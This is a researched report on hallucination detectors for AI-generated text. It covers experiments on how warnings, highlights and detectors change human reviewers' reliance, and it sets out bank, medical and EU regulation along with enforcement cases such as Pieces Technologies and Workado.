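One simple safeguard is a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students, who diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read ChatGPT's argument for the other diagnosis. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. They rarely took the advice even without the warning, so there was little reliance on ChatGPT for the warning to reduce, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

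*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 400 crowd workers received AI advice, half of it wrong. On questions from a law school admission test, a reminder to verify the advice helped people tell good advice from bad. Highlighting the words the model was least sure of made people more likely to reject bad advice, but they also tended to reject more good advice. Neither intervention significantly changed final scores, and neither helped people tell good advice from bad in a second task, estimating quantities. Each person answered only two questions per task, and the reminder's benefit could easily fade after people have seen it many times.

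Highlights worked much better in an experiment where they marked most of the serious errors. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 crowd workers to choose between pairs of cars with the help of an AI search tool. In the last task, the tool's first reply often gave a wrong measurement. The right car was chosen by 26% of people without highlights, 53% of those who saw low-confidence figures in red, and 58% of those who also saw high-confidence figures in green. People who saw the highlights often ran another search to check the figure, which took extra time. Because the tool usually highlighted the errors, the experiment does not show what happens when a highlighter misses one.

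An earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, with 90 people and no highlights, gives some idea of how people respond without warnings. On a question that the AI usually got wrong, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people who used an ordinary search engine. The AI users took about half as long per task and rated their tool as reliable as the search engine users rated theirs.

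Sources generally help more than explanations. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. They single out *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues' results are compatible with this. A source helps readers reject a wrong answer if they can see that it does not support the answer, but misleads them if they mistakenly think it does. Visual explanations may be no better than written ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from lowering clinicians' accuracy.

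Blanchard and colleagues also see promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) offers some support for this. Scholars who read AI answers about research papers rarely noticed invented citation details, and one did so only because the error was in their own name. When scholars worked from a list of error types, certain kinds of hallucination were among the errors they identified most often. A hospital could give its reviewers a similar list, with doses and dates at the top, whether or not it buys a detector.

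### Errors that the tool gets wrong or leaves unmarked

Testing whether a detector makes reviewers careless requires comparing people with and without the tool on errors that the tool missed. The closest test is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which crowd workers checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output, and one group worked unaided. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

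| What the workers saw | Correct when the assistant's verdict was right | Correct when the assistant's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except confidence | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Everything | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |

The quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but made people do worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. A verdict shown alone also seemed to lower accuracy when it was wrong, but this could have been chance. The wrong verdicts included false alarms as well as missed errors, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a mistaken approval.

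The benefits also shrank with practice. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and the full output lowered accuracy. A bank therefore cannot assume that a tool that helped beginners will help its skilled reviewers.

Highlights that mark supporting facts may reassure people in the same way as a report that no errors were found. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some with key facts highlighted. The highlights made checking faster but also tended to make students believe an answer was right.

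Reading less carefully after an approval can be reasonable, because approved answers contain fewer errors. The danger is that reviewers overestimate the detector. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up nine lines of a company's accounts to check a draft. Under the instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. A full check would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

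The actual error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave it as 3%, the AI reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. The reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the extra misses came from not looking up those lines. People may behave differently, but telling staff that a detector is "99% accurate" could also make them check less. Firms that use one AI to review another's work should also check what error rate the prompt implies.

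### An aid that improved review

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that checks debt collection files against legal requirements. The assistant gives a verdict on each requirement and links to the passages it is based on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students completed 408 reviews of real files from the Los Angeles Superior Court, half with the assistant and half without.

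Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The published figures imply that they caught 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for the unaided students. Much of the gain in accuracy came from a drop in the students' false alarms, from about 128 to about 70 on the five requirements where defects occurred.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but tended to catch slightly fewer than unaided students did on the same cases. The assistant's correct verdicts more than made up for this. Worledge and colleagues suggest that such tools help most when checking an answer is quicker than finding it. A student could confirm a payment date by reading one quotation instead of searching 55 pages for it. The files came from debt buyers rather than a language model, but a nurse checking a summary against a long record has a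 similar task.

Jain and colleagues got their best result by dividing the sentences between the AI and people. The AI decided the ones it was confident about, and people who had seen its quotations decided the rest by majority vote. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Nobody checked the AI's confident decisions, so any errors in them went uncorrected.

### When the layer reduces the errors that escape

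Whether a detection layer helps depends on three quantities. Let b be the share of errors that a reader catches without the tool, r the detector's recall, and u the share of unflagged errors that the reader still catches. If the reader fixes every flagged error, the layer reduces the number that escape when

(1 − r) × (1 − u) < 1 − b

Suppose a reader catches 50% of errors unaided, so half of them escape. The table shows how many escape with a detector:

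| Detector's recall | Reader catches 10% of unflagged errors | Reader catches 30% | Reader catches 50%, as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 49% | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| 80% | 18% | 14% | 10% |

A detector clearly increases escaped errors only when its recall is low and the reader is careless. The break-even recall is (b − u) / (1 − u), where b is the share of errors the reader would catch alone and u is the share of unflagged errors the reader catches when using the detector. It is 44% when u is 10%. If the reader stops looking for unflagged errors, the break-even recall equals b. A detector with recall above b therefore cannot increase escaped errors, as long as the reader fixes everything it flags.

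Some products could fall below the break-even point. Yu and colleagues measured the recall of Vectara's detector at 26.9% on one set of answers and 60.8% on another. If a reader catches 10% of unflagged errors, 66% of errors would escape at the lower recall and 35% at the higher.

Chanda and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much u might fall. Their physicians kept 65% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and 35% when a passage also seemed to support the AI. If a reader who catches 50% of errors kept the same proportions of those catches after a detector mistakenly approved an answer, u would be about 32% or 17%, and the break-even recall would be 26% or 40%. Good detectors exceed both recall figures, but physicians may react differently to a detector's approval than to an AI's rival diagnosis.

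Readers also vary widely in how many errors they catch unaided. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers without any information about sources could not tell true statements from hallucinations, so a detector could hardly make them worse at it. But *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. At a hospital with reviewers that good, many more errors could get through if a detector led them to check less carefully.

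Alarm fatigue can undo even a strong detector. If the reader fixes only a share f of the flagged errors, the share that escapes becomes

r × (1 − f) + (1 − r) × (1 − u)

If a detector flags 80% of errors and the reader catches 10% of the unflagged ones, the detector helps only if the reader fixes more than 60% of the flagged errors. If false alarms have led the reader to dismiss half of the correct flags, 58% of errors are missed, compared with 50% without a detector.

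*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, also found that failed corrections did more damage than missed flags. In its combined system, unflagged cases can still get an ordinary review, but flagged cases do not get a second review. If reviewers became careless about unflagged cases, missed flags would matter more than the simulation suggests.

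Omissions make the calculation less favourable. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, points out that a draft contains no sign of an authority it left out, so a reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the research. Detectors that check the draft's claims do not flag omissions either. If a third of all errors are omissions, a detector that catches 80% of false statements catches only 53% of all errors. With the same careless reader, 42% of errors would go unnoticed instead of 18%.

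### How far the experiments apply to hospitals, banks and law firms

| Experiment | Reviewers | Tool | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Research system | Their own unaided answers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Simulated AI product | Cases with right suggestions |
| Trial in NEJM Clinician | 44 physicians | ChatGPT, with planted errors | ChatGPT without planted errors |
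| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students | Prototype developed with a court | Unaided group |
| Jain and colleagues | Crowd workers | Research system | Unaided group |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, highlights | 120 crowd workers | Search tool built on GPT-3 | Same tool without highlights |

None of these experiments tested a commercial detection layer or measured how often professionals catch the hallucinations that such a layer has missed. The physicians' results suggest that expertise probably does not fully protect people from wrong advice. The size of the effect is much less certain, since it differed greatly between radiologists and pathologists. Crowd workers have less at stake than a doctor who signs a note, but a doctor may have less time to check it. Most of the experiments were too short to show alarm fatigue, which would develop over weeks of false alarms.

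A hospital could measure the missing figure itself. It would collect summaries containing errors that its detector missed, mix them with sound ones, and have clinicians review them in a test outside patient care. Only half of the clinicians would see the detector's verdicts. Both groups need to review the same errors, because errors that a detector misses may also be harder for people to notice. If clinicians who don't see the verdicts catch half of the errors, about 93 reviews of faulty summaries in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% among those who do.

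## What regulators ask firms to show

None of the regulators discussed here has set a minimum recall for a detector or a maximum hallucination rate for the text that gets past it. They mostly expect firms to test AI systems in proportion to the harm a mistake could do, keep checking them, and take responsibility for the results. US bank regulators leave generative AI out of their main guidance on validating models, although its wording may still cover some detectors.

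### The April 2026 guidance for US banks

For 15 years, large US banks validated their models under Federal Reserve guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC (which insures deposits) and the OCC (which supervises national banks) replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2 and by the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

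A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover a bank's chatbot or an LLM judge that checks the chatbot's answers. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made the same point in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

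The guidance is not enforceable, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. If a bank's chatbot misstated loan terms to thousands of customers, the bank could not use the footnote as a defence against a claim that it had broken consumer law.

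According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that carried the guidance, the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The OCC's list of *2026 Bulletins* (2026) shows no such request through 2 December. The OCC has since published a guide for its examiners, but banks still have no interagency guidance on validating generative AI.

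### What validation would involve for a detector

SR 26-2 describes sound validation in some detail. It does not mention hallucinations, but a bank could apply the same steps to a hallucination detector whether or not the guidance covers such tools.

The first step is to assess *conceptual soundness*, which means examining the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. For a detector, the bank would ask what it compares a draft with, how long a source it can read, and whether the errors it was trained on resemble the chatbot's. Some classifiers approve a claim if any document supports it. A reviewer of such a classifier would ask whether the bank's files still contain old fee schedules, because it could approve an outdated fee.

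*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what happened. A credit model predicts defaults, and the bank eventually learns who defaulted. A hallucination detector gets no such automatic feedback, so the bank needs people to check a random sample of answers, including ones the detector approved.

*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as products, customers and data change. A detector can get worse even if its own software doesn't change. If a bank launches a new mortgage or moves its chatbot to a newer language model, the chatbot may start to make different errors, and the detector's old test results may no longer apply.

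Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs to start earlier, the guidance recommends explaining the model's limits to the people concerned and adding controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For instance, a bank could record a new detector's verdicts for a month while staff continued to check every answer.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. The team that built the chatbot would probably not qualify. Under the guidance, banks should also assess the risk from their models together as well as individually, including their reliance on common data or assumptions. If a bank runs two detectors, validating each separately would not show how often both miss the same error.

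The regulators accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but the principles still apply. The bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for purpose. It can do the validation itself or hire outsiders. If it customises the product, it should document and justify the changes. For a detector, these would presumably include a new threshold. AWS's "up to 99%" claim would add little to the bank's validation evidence. The published counts for the same product would be far more useful, but the bank would still need to test the product on its own chatbot.

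SR 26-2 refers to a bank's "established performance thresholds" without giving any numbers. The bank decides how many missed errors are too many.

### Can the guidance cover a detector but not the chatbot?

The regulators have not addressed hallucination detectors, so whether their principles cover them can only be inferred from their definitions. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. In the footnote that excludes generative AI, they also state that the principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

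A trained classifier seems to fall under the guidance because it takes a source and a draft, applies statistical patterns learned from examples, and returns a score without writing any text. On this reading, a bank's chatbot could fall outside the guidance while the classifier that checks its answers falls under it. The table applies the definitions to the main kinds of detector.

| Detector | Within SR 26-2? | Reason |
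|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, such as LettuceDetect | Probably | Statistical method that returns scores and writes no text |
| LLM judge | No | Generative model |
| Language model fine-tuned to return only a verdict | Unclear | Generative model used as a classifier |
| Semantic entropy | Unclear | Statistical score calculated from generated answers |
| Exact search for a legal citation | No | Deterministic software |
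| Amazon's logic-based checks | Probably not | Generative models translate the answer, then a deterministic solver checks it |

A bank could object that the classifier is part of a generative AI system and that the whole system is out of scope. The footnote leaves this possibility open because it excludes generative "models" without specifying how to treat a system that combines several kinds of model. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, also describes the new definition of a model as narrower than the 2011 one, which makes the objection easier to defend. Even if the classifier is in scope, the bank may decide that it is immaterial and do little more than monitor it. That would be hard to justify for a detector that determines which answers reach customers without human review.

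The OCC's guide for examiners gives some support to treating a classifier separately from the generative system around it. In a footnote, OCC (2026) applies the April principles to non-generative AI and describes the new guide as "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems. An examiner reviewing a customer service chatbot might therefore use the April guidance for the classifier and the new guide for everything else.

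This could discourage banks from replacing an LLM judge with a small classifier, because the classifier might need more validation work even though a missed error would hurt the customer just as much. Validating the whole layer to the same standard, whatever detector it contains, would avoid the problem.

### What bank examiners may ask

The OCC's guide, published on 4 November 2026, follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" for what regulators used to call artificial intelligence. It sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that they need not use it to assess themselves. But the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the guide shows what examiners may consider.

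The OCC suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it fails, how much authority the bank gives it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same logic, a detector that releases answers directly to borrowers should get more testing than one that highlights doubtful phrases for an employee.

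Examiners may also distinguish between *human-in-the-loop* oversight, where a person approves each output before anyone uses it, and *human-on-the-loop* oversight, where a person monitors the system and can step in. Adding a detector often moves a firm from the first to the second, because staff stop reading the answers that the detector passes. A bank that makes this change should be able to show how many errors those answers contain.

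According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring under the guide may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A detector could be right 98% of the time and still miss every misquoted interest rate. The guide also suggests adapting validation to systems that give varying answers or that a vendor continuously updates, which is often the case with LLM judges.

Banks that buy a detector also have to manage the vendor. Federal regulators proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September 2026 and have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when carrying out regulated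 banking activities.

The proposal is less strict about what a bank must learn from a vendor. If a young company cannot share some information a bank requests, the bank may decide that other factors make up for it. Testing a detector on the bank's own chatbot answers could reasonably make up for training data the vendor won't disclose, but customer references could not, because customers rarely know what a detector missed. The proposal would also let banks manage vendor risk through a consortium. Several banks could then label one set of chatbot answers and test every detector on it, which would cost each bank less and give them comparable results.

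Regulators have begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Smaller banks may therefore still need records of how they tested a detector, even though SR 26-2 is less relevant to them.

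### US brokers and medical software

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, discusses hallucinations in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The report describes them as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, such as misread rules or wrong client or market data. It suggests that firms test a system's accuracy before using it, keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors.

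The report creates no new duties. FINRA has held since Regulatory Notice 24-09 in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm must supervise its business, and its communications with customers must be fair and not misleading whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. A detector can be part of that supervision, but a misleading message is still unacceptable if the detector passes it. The logs that FINRA suggests would also help a firm estimate how many errors the detector missed, as long as the firm keeps the answers that passed as well as those that were flagged.

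In medicine, what a firm must show depends largely on whether its software counts as a medical device. US law excludes decision support software that meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works with medical information, it gives recommendations to health professionals rather than patients, and it lets those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on these conditions for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

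The fourth condition resembles what a groundedness detector with links to the source can offer. However, a busy clinician who can check a source may not check it well. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a passage appeared to support the AI's wrong one.

An AI scribe that only documents a consultation generally falls outside the definition of a medical device, because it neither diagnoses nor recommends treatment. If it also suggests a diagnosis or a drug, it must meet the conditions for decision support or follow the rules for devices. The FDA may not have examined a scribe's detector, so the hospital's own test may be the only independent one.

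The FDA has discussed hallucinations as a risk of generative AI medical devices, including at an advisory committee meeting in November 2024. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report how they tested performance and how they plan to monitor it after sale. Manufacturers would presumably include any built-in hallucination detector in those tests.

### Europe and Singapore

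The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, unlike the US guidance. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or form part of many medical devices. A chatbot that explains card fees or a research tool for lawyers would usually not be high-risk.

The provider of a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state the accuracy measures in the instructions for use, and test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor how it works.

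Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A postponement that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The duty to state accuracy could help buyers, but the provider chooses the measure. A figure like the one Amazon gives for soundness might satisfy the duty but show little about how many correct answers the system withholds.

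NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats a scribe that summarises consultations as likely to be a medical device. A product that US law may leave unregulated therefore needs at least the lowest class of registration in Britain. Manufacturers certify that class themselves, so registration is not evidence of an independent test. The supplier and the NHS organisation must each complete a clinical safety assessment, clinicians must review the notes, and the organisation must monitor the product in use. NHS England also warns that organisations may remain liable for claims arising from a scribe's errors.

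The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025. Unlike SR 26-2, the draft covers generative AI and agents. Firms would list their AI systems and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. They would then match testing and monitoring to the rating. A detector is an AI system, so it would probably get its own entry and rating. Reliance is a useful criterion for detectors because even a small classifier would rate highly if it were the only check on a chatbot's answers.

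The table compares the texts. The last column is an inference, because none of them sets out specific rules for hallucination detectors.

| Text | Mentions hallucinations | Testing on the firm's own data | Numerical threshold | Monitoring | Detector as something to validate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, SR 26-2 | No | Outcomes analysis suited to the bank's use | Bank sets its own | Recommended | Probably, if non-generative |
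| US brokers, FINRA | Yes | Suggests testing, data not specified | None | Suggested | As part of supervision |
| US decision support, legal conditions | No | Not required if exempt | None | Not required if exempt | No, if exempt |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Provider must use data suited to the setting | Provider sets its own | Required | As part of the system |
| NHS England, AI scribes | Yes | Local safety assessment | None | Required | As part of the product |
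| Singapore, MAS draft | Yes | Testing in proportion to risk | None | Expected | Probably, as an AI system |

### Principles or fixed thresholds

Regulators prefer principles partly because the same product can carry different risks in different firms. SR 26-2 makes this argument about models in general, and it applies strongly to detectors. Suppose a regulator required every detector to have at least 90% recall. One bank's chatbot makes an error in 20% of its drafts and its detector catches 90% of those errors, so 200 get through in every 10,000 drafts. Another bank's chatbot makes an error in 0.5% of its drafts and its detector catches half, so 25 get through. The rule would approve the first bank's detector and reject the second's, although the first bank's customers receive eight times as many errors.

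A fixed threshold would also encourage firms to focus on meeting it, which a detector can do by flagging nearly everything. And a threshold that was demanding for the models of 2024 could be far too easy now.

Critics reply that principles leave too much to the firms. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. A bank that sets its own threshold can choose one that its detector already meets. If every bank also chooses its own measure, an examiner cannot easily tell which banks have a problem. Harker is more optimistic in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), arguing that examiners already have the tools to make sure AI systems operate safely without new rules.

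Those tools may have become weaker. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The change could spare banks pointless paperwork, but it may also mean that a missing validation report is no longer enough for formal criticism. Until a missed error causes a loss, documentation is nearly all an examiner has to judge a detector by. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop these policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. State attorneys general also want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance, according to Pape (2026) in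 *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

A threshold would work better if it applied to the answers customers receive instead of to the detector. A regulator could require, for example, that no more than one released answer in 1,000 contain an error that might cost a customer money. A bank could support that claim at the 95% confidence level by checking about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and finding no such errors. At five minutes per answer, this would take 250 hours. The rule would not favour any type of detector, and a bank could not meet it by flagging every answer if its staff then released the errors.

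The limit would still have to vary with the possible harm, since one wrong drug dose in 1,000 notes is much worse than one wrong branch opening time. A bank could also pass by using reviewers who overlook errors, so the regulator would need to recheck some of the answers itself. Instead of setting a limit, regulators could require all firms to report the same three counts: how many outputs the detector flagged, how many of those flags were correct, and how many errors people found in a random sample of the rest.

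## Enforcement, court cases and insurance

Bank supervisors let firms set their own error limits, but consumer protection law can require a vendor to justify an accuracy figure it advertises. When an error reaches a customer, patient or judge, a court may decide who pays for it, and the firm's insurer may not cover the loss.

### Pieces Technologies and a rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same rate written as a percentage.

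Texas investigated the advertised figures and announced a settlement in September 2024. The Texas Attorney General (2024) said the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement does not give a rate measured by the state, so readers cannot tell how far the true rate may have exceeded the advertised one.

Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate", and accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement. The parties asked a court only to approve the settlement, so no judge decided who was right. Pieces paid nothing, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024).

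Pieces accepted new duties for five years. The main one, quoted in Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), requires Pieces to disclose the meaning and calculation of any metric it advertises or hire an independent auditor. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and harmful uses. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) adds that the agreement bars unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. The warnings to customers matter because Pieces had advertised that its software drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", a slogan quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A hospital that took the slogan literally might have stopped checking the notes.

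The company's earlier figure was much higher. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and said it guaranteed the rate by contract. It attributed the result partly to "adversarial AI" and human supervision, so the rate apparently describes the errors that remained after a detection layer was applied. Its chief executive said the rate was improving rapidly and would soon be below one in a million. The product may have improved a hundredfold in about a year, but proving that would take a very large test.

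### How many outputs such a claim requires

Suppose a fraction p of all summaries contain a severe hallucination, and reviewers check n summaries chosen at random. The chance that they find no severe hallucination is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of severe errors were 1 in 100,000, reviewers who checked 300,000 summaries would have about a 5% chance of finding none. If they do find none, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the required sample is about 3 divided by the rate. If reviewers find one error, the required sample rises to about 4.7 divided by the rate.

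| Claimed maximum rate | Reviews needed if no severe error turns up | Reviews needed if one turns up | Hours for the smaller sample, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,700,000 | 250,000 |

The 25,000 hours in the second row are about a year of work for 13 people. If the reviewers noticed only 80% of severe errors, they would need to check 375,000 summaries instead of 300,000. Pieces had enough summaries for this, since Fierce Healthcare reports that it had generated more than 5.4 million. Up to 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination at the advertised maximum rate, and up to 5,400 at the 2023 maximum.

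The vendor also has to define what it counts and how it categorizes errors. If "1 per 100,000" referred to sentences and each summary had 20 of them, about one summary in 5,000 would contain a severe error. A narrow definition of "severe" would lower the rate without making the summaries safer. The disclosures that Texas required would let a hospital check both points if the vendor's description of its method includes the number of outputs reviewed.

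### Workado and the evidence behind 98%

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado, which sold software that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. This is different from detecting hallucinations, because who wrote a text doesn't determine whether it is true. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing found only 53% on general-purpose content.

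According to the FTC complaint, the gap arose because the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain text. Workado had not built the model and relied on test results that the developers had published online. It never tested the model on the kind of text its customers submitted.

The 53% figure is ambiguous. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", which would be true if 53% were its overall accuracy. But the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes it as the share of non-academic AI-generated text that the model classified correctly, which is recall. If the model caught 53% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 2% of human ones, it would be right about 75% of the time on an even mix, well above a coin toss but well below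 98%.

The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its AI-text detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

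The order binds only Workado, but the law behind it, section 5 of the FTC Act, prohibits deceptive practices in general, so a company that sells hallucination detectors also needs evidence before it advertises an accuracy figure. The evidence has to match the claim. A vendor that tests on news summaries and then advertises the result to hospitals would repeat Workado's mistake. It is unclear how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring expects regulators to ask about both the training and the testing of a model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

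### Later cases and a proposed federal policy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. It mainly targets companies that secretly steer their models' answers towards ideological or other goals. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), hallucinations alone do not raise concerns under section 5, because they result from technical limits rather than design decisions.

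The proposal treats unintended model errors differently from deliberate distortion, but a false statement about how often the model makes mistakes is the company's own claim, so vendors still can't advertise freely. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) also notes that a company cannot rely on disclosures buried in fine print. Prominently advertising "99% accurate" while leaving the test conditions in the terms of service would therefore still be risky.

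Several states have since sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Iowa alleged in an October 2026 complaint that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Texas sued the same month under its deceptive trade practices laws and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (Smalley, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, 2026). California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). These suits concern harm to users and broad promises of safety. None depends on a published error rate for a hallucination detector, so Pieces remains the closest precedent, and its settlement decided very little about the facts.

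### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known ruling on a company's liability for a chatbot's mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused to give him the reduced fare.

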